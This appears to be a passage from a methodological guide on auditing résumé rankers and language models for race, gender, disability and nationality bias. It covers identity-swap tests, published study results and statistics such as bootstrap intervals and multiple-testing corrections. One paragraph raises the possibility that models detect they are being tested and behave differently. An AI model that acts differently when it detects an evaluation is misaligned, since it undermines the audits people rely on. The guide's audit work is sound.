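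|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.938 | 0.640 | 0.647 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.77 | 0.919 | 0.684 | 0.624 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.76 | 0.928 | 0.689 | 0.673 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.620 |

Match Score has by far the best results for race. On gender, GPT-4o and o3-mini are both closer to equality than Match Score, though o3-mini only slightly, so the claim that Match Score is fairer doesn't hold for every attribute.

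The set-up of the comparison also favours Match Score. Eightfold trained its model on hiring data, whereas the language models got one prompt and no training for the task. If recruiters saw Match Score before choosing whom to interview, their choices would also have made it look more accurate.

Another problem is that the models selected different shares of the candidates. The team counted a candidate as selected if their score was at or above the model's median. This should select about half, but ties at the median raised the share by a different amount for each model. Match Score selected 60% of men and 64% of women, GPT-4o selected 68% of both, and Llama 4 Maverick selected 56% of men and 52% of women.

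Impact ratios usually move closer to 1 as a model selects more people. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. The impact ratio is 0.90 when 65% of the lower-scoring group are selected, 0.86 when half are, and 0.72 when a tenth are. Different selection rates can't explain all of Match Score's lead on race, since GPT-4o selected more people and still had a much lower ratio. But they make the ratios hard to compare, and results with a cutoff at the median may look much better than results for a short interview list.

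The data also don't form a common pool for a single job, because people applied for different jobs and the team analysed all the applicant-job pairs together. If one group applied more often for jobs that suited them, the model could score that group higher without ranking anyone unfairly within a job. Anzenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of who applies where.

The study is reasonable evidence that a specially trained model beat general models given a single prompt on Eightfold's data. It is weak evidence that language models in general are less fair, especially since the models tested are now old. The data cover only gender and race, so the study can't show whether the models are fair with respect to age, disability or LGBTQ+ status.

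### Toolkits for running the rankers

*FairDiverse* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a free Python toolkit that includes 28 fairness and diversity methods and 16 basic rankers and recommenders. A tester chooses the data and method in a settings file, and the toolkit trains the model and calculates the metrics. Using the same code for all the methods removes many accidental differences between them, and the settings file records the tester's choices.

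The published list of methods includes CIF-Rank, LFR and iFair, but not FA\*IR or DetGreedy. A separate Python package offers FA\*IR, but Ahnert and colleagues found that it supports lists of at most 400 people and that it crashed on their photographs.

The toolkit's published results use default settings, and some methods are new versions of the original code, so a poor score doesn't necessarily mean the method is poor. The scores also need interpreting because the results table treats a higher share of the top 100 as better, even when a group's share already matches its share of the pool. In a test on criminal defendants, Black women made up 10% of the pool and 10% of RankNet's top 100. With iFair, their share of the top 100 rose to 42%.

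## Testing rankers with résumés that differ only in identity

If a ranker places women below men, it may be reacting to their names or to something else in their résumés. An identity-swap test checks the first explanation by comparing where the ranker puts copies of a résumé that differ only in a signal of a protected attribute, such as a name.

Economists first used this method on employers. In an experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026).

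### How to run the test

1. **Write the base résumés.** They describe qualifications but give no name, age or other sign of identity. Yashwant and colleagues include unsuitable candidates as well as suitable ones, because a ranker could also favour a group by promoting its unqualified members.
2. **Make the copies.** Each copy adds one signal, such as a woman's name. A second copy needs the matching signal for the comparison group, such as a man's name.
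3. **Check that the signal works.** Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, changed names and pronouns in real applications for teaching jobs, then asked eight language models to state each applicant's race and gender. In most cases, the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.
4. **Rank every copy** for the same job and against the same competitors.
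5. **Measure what changed:** the score, the rank, and whether the candidate makes the shortlist.
6. **Make a change that shouldn't matter,** such as replacing one man's name with another. This shows how far candidates move for reasons unrelated to the protected attribute.

If a tester compares résumés with women's names only to nameless versions, the effect of having any name can look like a gender effect. In Webster's audit of chatbots, the fast version of Gemini gave one underqualified résumé a lower score when it had a name, whether a man's or a woman's. The fast version of Claude gave a well-qualified résumé a higher score when it had a name of either gender. The fast version of DeepSeek, by contrast, raised one résumé's score only for women's names.

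The choice of competitors in step 4 also matters. Suppose four men apply for a job, the employer will interview two, and the ranker takes three points off any résumé with a woman's name.

| Candidate | Score with man's name | Score with woman's name | Original place | Place if only this name changes | Place if all four names change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 84 | 81 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 80 | 77 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
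| R | 79 | 76 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| S | 75 | 72 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Q loses an interview when the tester changes one name at a time. If the tester changes all four names together, the ranking stays the same because every candidate loses three points. A test that ranks women's copies only against each other would therefore miss this bias unless the tester also looked at the scores.

Averages can also hide changes in rank. If a woman's name moves half the candidates up ten places and the other half down ten, the signed average change is zero but the average absolute change is ten. The absolute average shows how much the name affects rank, but the signed average is needed to show whether a group is at a disadvantage.

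### What the test proves and what it misses

If a résumé ranks lower when only its identity signal changes, the signal caused the drop. The tester doesn't need merit scores to conclude this, because both versions have the same qualifications.

The test can't detect harm that comes through real differences between people's careers. Suppose a ranker penalises career breaks, and more women than men have taken one. Changing the name on a résumé leaves the break where it was, so both copies get the same penalty and the ranker passes. Among real applicants, the penalty would still fall mostly on women. (The causal method used with PopResume tries to measure such indirect effects.)

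Gaebler and colleagues found signs of this limit in their own data from 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. Removing names and pronouns had little effect on the differences in selection rates between groups, and language models could still accurately infer race and gender from the rest of the application. A ranker's output could therefore depend on a person's group even if it doesn't depend on names.

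### White and Black names in 2024

Wilson and Caliskan (2024) ran an identity-swap test on three embedding models: E5-mistral-7b-instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. To real résumés without names, they added 80 names that signalled Black men, Black women, white men or white women. The models ranked these résumés for real job descriptions in nine occupations, from chief executive to schoolteacher. The test paired job descriptions with sets of 80 equally qualified candidates in 39,814 combinations, which gave about 9 million scores across the three models.

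Résumés with white names did significantly better in 85.1% of tests, and those with Black names did significantly better in 8.6%. When GritLM ranked accountants and auditors, résumés with white names had an advantage of about 10% in reaching the top tenth of the list.

In August 2026, Wilson, Kang and colleagues reanalysed the data and objected to this way of reporting it (*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*). An average over many jobs doesn't show how much the result varies between jobs. A count of significant tests shows that a difference is common but not how large it is.

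The impact ratio for white and Black men in GritLM's top 50, calculated separately for each case, averaged 0.763 but ranged from 0.042 to 1. If the two groups were the same size, a ratio of 0.042 means that one group got about two of the 50 places and the other got 48. The ratio fell below 0.8, the usual American rule of thumb for discrimination, in 55% of cases. With a cut-off of 0.666, only 21% of cases counted as discriminatory.

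The objection to averages is sound, but the 55% figure should be compared with what chance would produce. This version of the ratio always divides the lower selection rate by the higher one, so random variation can only push it below 1. If a fair coin decided which group got each of the 50 places, the ratio would average about 0.81 and fall below 0.8 in 48% of cases, although drawing people from a small pool would make low ratios rarer. A large share of the 55% might therefore occur without bias, though the most extreme lists are much harder to attribute to chance. The ratio also treats a list that favours Black men the same as one that favours white men, so it can't show which group lost out in a particular case.

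### Yes-or-no decisions by 14 models

Gao and colleagues tested chat models in June 2026. They used about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and made four pairs of profiles for each, or 24,024 pairs in total. The profiles in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They gave each model one profile at a time and asked for a "yes" or "no" on whether the candidate should get a phone interview. They also compared men's and women's names in 48,048 pairs.

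The table shows the gaps in percentage points. A positive number means that more white people, or more men, got a "yes". An asterisk marks gaps that the team couldn't distinguish from zero.

| Model | "Yes" answers in the race test | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
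| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16* | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03* |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16* | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 | Not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
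| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white and male names. None of the 13 later models clearly did. Nine of them significantly favoured Black names, and ten of the twelve with gender results favoured women. Most gaps were under two percentage points, but Claude 3 Haiku's was 5.8 points, which is large for a model that approved only a quarter of candidates.

Gao and colleagues suggest that training models to follow human preferences has reversed the direction of bias. Results from the later models support the claim that the old pattern no longer holds. But GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model in the data from before 2024, so we can't tell whether it was typical of its time.

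A candidate's name may affect many decisions even when the gap between groups is small. GPT-oss-120b approved only the white candidate in 1,382 pairs and only the Black candidate in 1,421, so it gave different answers in 12% of pairs, but the differences nearly cancelled out. The test doesn't show how many of these differences were caused by race, because it had no pairs in which both names signalled the same group. GPT-oss-120b's results also varied for some other reason, since it approved 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test.

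The models never compared candidates, so the study can't show how far a name would move someone in a ranking. If a model scores candidates and many are almost tied, even a slight preference could change the order considerably.

### Before and after alignment training

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then give it alignment training, which teaches it to follow instructions and respond in ways people prefer. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 20 models with this training and nine without it.

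The researchers generated 100 candidates for each of 177 occupations, with varying education, experience, skills and grades. Each résumé had eight versions, covering every combination of man or woman, Black or white, and disabled or not. A block near the top stated all three attributes, and the résumés had no names. Each model chose between two candidates 70,800 times.

The paired candidates also differed in their qualifications, so the team used a regression to separate the effect of each attribute. The first two columns of figures give the change in the log odds of being chosen, where zero means no effect. The last column expresses the result for aligned models as choices between two otherwise equal candidates.

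| Candidate | Models without alignment training | Aligned models | Times chosen per 100 by aligned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, against a man | +0.026 | +0.119 | 53 |
| Black, against white | +0.019 | +0.079 | 52 |
| Disabled, against non-disabled | −0.035 | −0.066 | 48 |

All 20 aligned models favoured women, and 18 favoured Black candidates. Disability helped candidates with some models and hurt them with others, but its average effect was negative. The effect was largest in Olmo-3-7B. Combining attributes, such as being both disabled and a woman, had no significant extra effect.

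Wang, Shen and Thaler compared ten aligned models with their pre-alignment versions to isolate the effect of alignment training. The advantage for women grew by 396% and the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, while the penalty for disability grew by 152%.

These percentages are large partly because the earlier versions chose almost at random. They barely responded to qualifications either, and alignment training increased the weight of every qualification by 235% to 352%. One way to account for this is to express each effect in months of work experience, using the study's own estimates.

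| Attribute | Before alignment training | After alignment training |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | Worth 3.3 extra months | Worth 3.8 extra months |
| Black | Worth 2.4 extra months | Worth 2.9 extra months |
| Disabled | Costs 4.4 months | Costs 2.6 months |

Measured this way, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew only slightly, and the disability penalty shrank. The study is strong evidence that aligned models react to stated attributes. It is weaker evidence that alignment made identity matter more relative to qualifications, and the figures for disability suggest that it mattered less.

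### Why studies disagree about who benefits

| Study | Rankers | Signal | Task | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 embedding models | Name | Rank by similarity to the job description | Mostly white names |
| Gaebler and colleagues | 8 chat models | Name, title and pronouns | Rate an application from 1 to 5 | Women; generally Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | Name | Answer yes or no | White people, men |
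| Gao and colleagues | 13 later chat models | Name | Answer yes or no | Black people and women, or no clear difference |
| Wang, Shen and Thaler | 20 aligned models | Stated attributes | Choose one of two | Women, Black people, non-disabled people |

The type of model may explain part of the disagreement. The embedding models mostly favoured white names, while nearly all the chat models leaned the other way or showed no clear gap. The language models Castleman and colleagues tested fit this pattern, as they tended to select white men least often when forced to choose between equal candidates. A plausible reason is that chat models have had more training in how to treat people from different groups. But no study in the table gave an embedding model and a chat model the same résumés, so differences between the résumé pools could also be responsible.

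Model type can't fully explain the conflicting results, because GPT-3.5 favoured white men's names in the test by Gao and colleagues but rated women and minority applicants higher in the test by Gaebler and colleagues. The two teams may have used different releases of the model, and their tasks were very different. In Gao's test, the model gave a one-word answer about a short profile for an entry-level job and approved 91% of candidates. In Gaebler's test, it read a résumé and an interview transcript from an applicant for a teaching job, wrote a summary and gave several ratings.

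The wording of the prompt seems to matter less than the task. Gaebler and colleagues reworded their prompt four times, removed the request for a summary, left out the interviews, and told GPT-3.5 to follow American anti-discrimination guidance. They also replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. The general pattern held after every change. This is good evidence that the result was stable for that model and those applications, but Gao and colleagues found the opposite, so the result doesn't hold for every hiring task.

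An employer therefore can't rely on a published result for the same model. The test has to use the employer's own kind of job, prompt and output.

### Disability

*Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 with an ordinary CV and an enhanced version that added a leadership award, a scholarship, a presentation and membership of an organisation, all connected with disability. GPT-4 compared the two CVs ten times for each type of disability.

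| Disability mentioned | Times the enhanced CV came first, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Disability in general | 5 |
| Blindness | 5 |
| Depression | 2 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 |
| Deafness | 1 |

The enhanced CV came first in only 15 trials, out of a total that the paper gives as 70 in one place and 60 in another. If the additions had made no difference, it should have come first about half the time. Glazko and colleagues argue that it should always have come first, because the additions were real achievements. By that standard, even its five wins in ten trials for blindness show a penalty.

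The extra awards can't easily explain why an enhanced CV loses, so a loss is convincing evidence of a penalty. A win doesn't rule out a penalty, because the awards may have outweighed it. Glazko and colleagues also tried a version of GPT-4 customised to reduce the bias. With this version, the CV that mentioned disability in general won all ten trials, but the one that mentioned depression still won only two.

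A fairer comparison would give the other CV equivalent achievements, such as a leadership award from an organisation unconnected with disability. Any remaining gap would then be easier to attribute to disability.

The study has few trials, and they repeat the same comparisons rather than covering many candidates and jobs. It is reasonable evidence that GPT-4 penalised some disabilities on that CV, but weak evidence about today's models. Wang, Shen and Thaler provide much broader evidence and found that reporting a disability lowered the odds of being chosen by about 6% on average. However, they did not name the disability on their résumés. The smaller study found large differences between deafness, depression and blindness, so this average could hide serious penalties for particular conditions.

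Employers appear to discriminate against disabled applicants more than the models do. Wang, Shen and Thaler cite an analysis of earlier experiments in which employers gave disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses. That figure isn't directly comparable with their own 6%, because the employers decided whether to respond to an application, while the models had to choose between two candidates.

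### Nationality

Evidence on nationality is limited. The most direct test is in a master's thesis by Shkajoti (2026), *Auditing Bias in AI-Based Hiring Systems*, which covers one small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Shkajoti generated 384 CVs with Italian, Albanian, Moroccan or British cues, for men and women at four levels of seniority and in three writing styles. The model produced 48 rankings of eight equally qualified candidates each.

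| Nationality | Average score compared with Italian | First places | Appearances in the top three, out of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | +0.023 | 42 | 84 |
| Albanian | +0.016 | 5 | 47 |
| Moroccan | +0.006 | 1 | 9 |
| Italian | — | 0 | 4 |

Scores can range from −1 to 1, so the gaps are tiny. The résumés were otherwise identical, so these gaps still decided almost every ranking. Gender had an even smaller effect on scores. Men scored 0.005 higher on average, but a man came first in all 48 rankings.

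Candidates in a real pool would usually differ much more in their qualifications, so gaps of this size would matter mainly between candidates who were nearly tied. The thesis is good evidence that this model reacts to the cues, but the count of first places exaggerates how often the cues would decide who gets an interview.

Writing style also changed the result. The Albanian advantage over Italian candidates was 0.026 in one style and 0.004 in another, so a tester who used only one style could have reported a clear effect or almost none. The British advantage appeared in all three styles, but part of it may come from the similarity between the British cues and the wording of the job descriptions rather than from nationality itself.

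### Age and LGBTQ+ status

None of these tests isolates age. Yashwant and colleagues include "older" candidates, but they always change at least two other attributes too. Employers called back older applicants less often in the 40,208 applications described earlier, but that is evidence about human decisions rather than rankers.

Age is also unusually hard to change on its own. Suppose a candidate graduated in 2014 and has worked ever since. Changing the graduation year to 1989 makes the candidate about 25 years older, and the tester has to either leave those years empty, which looks like a career gap, or fill them with jobs, which adds experience. One compromise is to list only the last ten years of work in both versions, so that only the graduation date differs. Testing a younger candidate with an unexplained gap would still help show how much of the effect comes from the gap.

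None of the tests varies sexual orientation or gender identity, so they provide no evidence about LGBTQ+ candidates. A basic test could compare two résumés with the same experience, one from the treasurer of an LGBTQ+ staff network and the other from the treasurer of a different staff network. Trans candidates whose certificates are in a former name would need a separate test.

### A full test from a staffing firm

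Yashwant and colleagues published a detailed method in August 2026 and presented their results as a worked example, not as an assessment of a product in use. Six of the seven authors work for the staffing firm ManpowerGroup, which has a commercial interest in matching software.

The example has five jobs and 100 base candidates. Each candidate has an original résumé and nine altered copies, so each type of alteration has 500 comparisons with the original. One language model writes the copies, and another extracts each candidate's role, skills, education and similar details. An embedding model then ranks the candidates by how closely these details match the job.

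The table gives the range for the nine altered versions, which the paper labels V01 to V09.

| Metric | Range | Needed to pass | Flagged for investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in score | +0.001 to +0.007 | Within 0.02 of zero | None |
| Average absolute change in rank, divided by 10 | 0.43 to 0.53 | 0.50 or less | V06 |
| Candidates who enter or leave the top 10 | 1.6% to 3.2% | 5% or less | None |
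| Share of the original top 10 that stays | 84% to 92% | 80% or more | None |
| Impact ratio | 0.84 to 0.92 | 0.80 or more | None |
| Share of suitable candidates in the top 15 | 0.82 to 0.88 | 0.80 or more | None |
| nDCG in the top 15 | 0.78 to 0.84 | 0.80 or more | V04, V07 and the original |
| Change in the selection rate of suitable candidates | 0 to 0.04 | 0.10 or less | None |
| Larger change in selection rate, for suitable or unsuitable candidates | 0 to 0.04 | 0.10 or less | None |

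Counting the original as a tenth version gives 90 results, of which 86 passed, four needed investigation and none failed. The software labelled the overall risk low.

The method's strengths are that it includes unsuitable candidates, sets the thresholds in advance, and reports several kinds of change. Scores barely changed, but the average candidate moved between four and five places in a list of 100. A tester who looked only at scores would have missed this movement.

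But the example can't support a conclusion about any protected attribute, because every copy differs from the original in at least two ways. The original represents a young man with a French name who lives nearby, speaks French and has no disability. V06 represents an older, disabled woman. V09 represents a disabled man who also speaks English, which could be a useful qualification. If V09 ranked higher or lower than the original, nobody could tell whether the disability or the English was the cause.

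The ranking step has the weakness shown by the four candidates P to S. The software ranks each résumé only against others of the same version, so subtracting the same number of points from every disabled candidate would leave the ranks unchanged. Each version's top ten also contains ten people whatever their scores. The "impact ratio" therefore measures how many of the same individuals stay in the top ten, rather than how often each group gets selected. A value of 0.84 means that 84% of the individuals in the top ten remained there.

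For the same reason, three of the nine metrics contain the same information, so passing all three amounts to a single pass. With 100 candidates per job, if an average of 1.6 people leave the top ten, another 1.6 must enter. This means 3.2% of the candidates move in or out, 84% of the original top ten stays, and the impact ratio is 0.84.

It's also unclear why the candidates moved. The extracted details have no field for a name, age or disability, so the embedding model may never have received many of the identity signals. Small differences in how the language models wrote or summarised each copy could have moved candidates instead. The example doesn't compare two copies with the same identity, which would have shown how much candidates move when identity stays the same.

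Yashwant and colleagues propose checking that the copies keep the same qualifications by measuring how much each copy's score differs from the original's. The test measures bias the same way, so this check can't show whether a score changed because the language model altered the candidate's skills or because the ranker reacted to identity. Asking recruiters to compare the qualifications in a sample of copies, with the identity signals hidden, would be more informative.

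### Signals that change more than identity

Names can signal social class as well as race or gender. Suppose 15 of a test's 20 Black names are more common in poorer families, compared with 5 of its 20 white names. A ranker that takes two points off such names, regardless of race, would score the Black names one point lower on average. The ranker would be reacting to class rather than race, but the gap would still matter to an employer because the penalty would fall more heavily on Black applicants.

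The choice of names can make this worse. Gaebler and colleagues used the 20 first and last names that most strongly predicted each combination of race and gender in voter records. Names this distinctive make race and gender easy to detect, but may also carry strong associations with class, region or generation. Using names from a range of social backgrounds and reporting the results for each name helps. If only a few names account for the gap, the tester should find out what else they have in common.

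Gaebler and colleagues took more care with universities, which can also reveal race or gender. They replaced each applicant's real university with one chosen at random from three large, diverse universities in Texas, so that it wouldn't contradict or reinforce the race or gender suggested by the name.

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use. Yashwant and colleagues report that the language models they used to write résumés sometimes stopped to ask whether the request was for a legitimate bias audit, and their software automatically answers yes. A ranking model might also detect such clues. A block that states a candidate's race, gender and disability is a much more obvious clue than a name.

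None of these studies measured how much recognizing the test affects a model's ranking. The closest evidence comes from Gaebler and colleagues, who found that telling GPT-3.5 to follow anti-discrimination guidance hardly changed its ratings. More capable models may react more strongly. A tester can reduce the risk of recognition by placing the identity signal where it would normally appear, mixing the copies with ordinary résumés, and never showing a model two copies of the same résumé together.

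Finally, a language model might rank text higher if it wrote that text. Any such bias cancels out when a program changes only the name, because the rest of the text is identical. The bias matters more when a model rewrites each copy, since one version may end up closer to that model's usual style. Yashwant and colleagues recommend using one company's model to write the résumés and another's to rank them, but they haven't yet measured the effect. In Castleman and colleagues' tests, neither Gemini nor Claude was consistently better at judging résumés it had written. That is some reassurance about accuracy, but it doesn't rule out a bias between two equally qualified candidates.

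## Telling a real difference from noise

One ranker can score better on fairness than another just because of which jobs and candidates the tester happened to choose. Published results seldom help readers tell whether this has happened. Of 28 sets of hiring-fairness results that Wilson and colleagues reviewed, 21 gave single figures with no indication of how much they might vary.

### How many people a group needs

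Suppose 15 of the candidates for a job are LGBTQ+, and a ranker puts six of them (40%) in the top half of its list. A fair ranker would put about half of them there. A 95% interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result. For small groups, a good choice is the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the size of the group and z is 1.96. The table shows the interval for a 40% rate in groups of different sizes.

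| Group size | Members in the top half | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 | 20% to 64% |
| 60 | 24 | 29% to 53% |
| 150 | 60 | 33% to 48% |

With 15 people in the group, the ranker could be treating it fairly, favouring it or putting it at a serious disadvantage. Only the largest group's interval excludes 50%. If the true rate were 35%, a tester would need about 85 group members for an 80% chance of detecting the difference from 50%.

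Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how lopsided a group's results must be, given its size, before a test can reject parity. If half of all candidates are shortlisted, a group of four has a 6% chance of having no one shortlisted by chance alone, so even that result isn't significant at the 5% level. If one candidate in ten is shortlisted, a group needs at least 29 members for having no one shortlisted to be significant. The 1,730 synthetic CVs include only 14 or 15 LGBTQ+ people, which is too few to meet that threshold.

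Small groups also make it harder to identify the worst-treated group, because they produce the most extreme rates by chance. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a gap that chance can't explain, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. A gap of 20 percentage points counts as 5 if its interval runs from 5 to 35, but as zero if the interval runs from −10 to 50, because that range includes zero.

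Recording a zero for any group too small to test prevents a group of three from deciding the comparison, but it also means a ranker can get a perfect score because every group was too small. A tester should list groups with a zero and wide intervals as unresolved, not as fairly treated.

### Why to resample jobs

In a test with 20 jobs and ten women per job, the 200 placements of women are not independent, because a ranker that misreads one job description may push down all ten women for that job at once. If the results of women in the same job have a correlation of 0.2, the 200 placements carry about as much information as 71 independent ones.

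Treating related results as independent can make an average look much more precise than it is. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated standard errors, which measure how much an average would typically vary between samples, for several language model tests. For a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, grouping the questions by passage made the standard error three times as large as treating every question as independent.

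An employer choosing a ranker usually wants to know how it will behave on future jobs, so the job is the natural unit. The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by drawing new sets of jobs from the ones already tested:

1. Calculate each ranker's fairness score for every job.
2. Draw as many jobs as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some jobs appear twice or more and others not at all.
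3. Average each ranker's scores over this draw, using the same draw for every ranker.
4. Record the difference between the rankers' averages.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times.
6. Sort the recorded differences and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest span the 95% interval.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, where the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives nearly the same interval. The bootstrap is more useful for measures such as MinSkew or a ratio of total exposures, which have no simple formula for the standard error.

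The bootstrap can't make up for too few jobs. Yashwant and colleagues resampled jobs to get intervals for how much of the original top ten stayed in place, but their example has only five jobs. Five jobs allow just 126 different draws, and the resulting intervals tend to be too narrow. Even if one ranker is fairer than another on all five jobs, the difference could be noise, because one of two equally fair rankers would come out ahead on all five about 6% of the time.

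The unit to resample depends on the question. A company that fills the same warehouse job every month cares more about new applicants than new job descriptions, so it should resample candidates. If the ranker reads several candidates together, the company must rerun it on each new sample. In an identity-swap test, all copies of one résumé should be resampled together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples whole questions rather than their individual paraphrases.

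When the same people appear in every job, as in the pool of 4,019 freelancers, resampling jobs shows how the result might change with new jobs for those people, but not with different people.

### What a common pool gains from pairing

Some jobs are hard for every ranker to handle fairly, perhaps because the few women who applied have unusual careers. If two rankers order the same candidates for the same jobs, their scores tend to rise and fall together, and much of this variation cancels out when the tester subtracts one score from the other. For rankers X and Y, whose per-job scores have a correlation of r, the standard error (SE) of the difference is

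√(SE_X² + SE_Y² − 2 × r × SE_X × SE_Y)

If both rankers' scores have the same variance, comparing them on a common pool multiplies the standard error of their difference by √(1 − r), where r is the correlation between their scores. A correlation of 0.8 reduces the standard error to 0.45 times its value with separate pools, where r is zero.

Suppose a tester compares the rankers on 40 jobs, their average scores differ by 0.04, and each ranker's scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 across jobs.

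| Design | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pools, 40 jobs each | 0.034 | −0.026 to 0.106 |
| Common pool, correlation 0.8 | 0.015 | 0.011 to 0.069 |

Only the common pool shows that one ranker scored reliably higher. Separate pools would need 200 jobs per ranker for the same precision. (Miller gives an example in which a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by a third, but the formula gives a half.)

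The gain disappears if the tester calculates an interval for each ranker and checks whether the intervals overlap. In this example they do overlap, although the paired difference is clear. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that one error bar per model can't in general work for every comparison, because the uncertainty of a difference depends on the pair. A report should therefore give intervals for the differences.

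### Variation between runs

Noise also comes from differences between runs of the same language model. These differences can be larger than the reported gap between two models, according to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models.

Averaging several runs per job reduces this noise but leaves the variation between jobs. In one of Miller's examples with yes-or-no scores, two runs per question cut the variance of the average by a third and four runs cut it by half, but more runs could never cut it by more than two thirds. The tester should average the runs for each job first and then resample the jobs. Counting five runs on 40 jobs as 200 independent observations would make the result look far more certain than it is.

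Miller also advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, just to get steadier results. A model that ranks the man higher in 60% of close comparisons might then rank him higher every time. A lower temperature suits the test only if the employer will use it too.

Prompt wording and the choice of judge also add uncertainty. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the usual standard errors, which leave out both, are 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is half its proper size, a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 67% of the time.

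The numerical precision of the hardware can change whether a model passes a fairness test. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) used language models to predict people's employment status from census records, a yes-or-no task rather than a ranking. For one model, a cheaper low-precision set-up raised the share of people selected from 45% to 54% and reduced the gap between men and women from 0.057 to 0.042, so the model went from failing to passing at a limit of 0.05.

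At the thresholds fixed before the test, whenever changing the set-up changed a pass-or-fail verdict, the interval included the limit. A tester who checked the interval would have called those results unresolved under either set-up.

### Thirty tests and a likely false alarm

Suppose a tester checks six rankers for bias on five attributes, which makes 30 tests. Each produces a p-value, the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the ranker is fair. With a cut-off of 5%, each test of a fair ranker has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent and all six rankers are fair, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

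Tests on a common pool aren't independent, so the exact chance will differ, but the expected number of false alarms is still 1.5. Comparing every ranker with every other on each attribute would take 75 tests.

There are two common corrections, and both begin by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest.

The Holm correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/30, the next with 0.05/29, and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its limit, and only the results before that point count as significant. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less, however the tests are related.

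The Benjamini–Hochberg correction sorts the 30 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in place *i* with a limit of *i* × 0.05/30. The last result whose p-value is at or below its limit counts as significant, as do all the results before it. On average, no more than 5% of the significant results should then be false positives, provided the tests are independent or related in certain ways.

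In this invented example, the 24 p-values not shown are all above 0.05.

| Place | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.0011 | 0.0017 | 0.0033 |
| 3 | 0.0030 | 0.0018 | 0.0050 |
| 4 | 0.0048 | 0.0019 | 0.0067 |
| 5 | 0.0070 | 0.0019 | 0.0083 |
| 6 | 0.0310 | 0.0020 | 0.0100 |

Six results are significant without correction, five with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and two with the Holm correction. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first screening, where a false alarm leads only to some further checking. Holm is safer when a single finding could lead an employer to reject a product or accuse its maker of discrimination.

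Neither correction works if the tester leaves out tests that found nothing. Someone who runs 30 tests and corrects only for the six most interesting ones will still get too many false alarms.

### Showing that two rankers are equally fair

A test may find no significant difference because it had too little data. The ranking of the 15 LGBTQ+ candidates doesn't depart significantly from parity, but that is no reason to think the ranker treats them fairly. To claim that two rankers are equally fair, the tester has to show that any difference is too small to matter.

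Showing that two rankers are equivalent requires a margin, the largest difference the tester is willing to ignore. The tester then runs two one-sided tests (TOST), one for whether the difference is above the negative margin and one for whether it is below the positive margin. If both succeed at the 5% level, the rankers are equivalent within that margin. An easy way to run both tests is to check whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between the two margins.

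The next table uses a margin of 0.05.

| Observed difference | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
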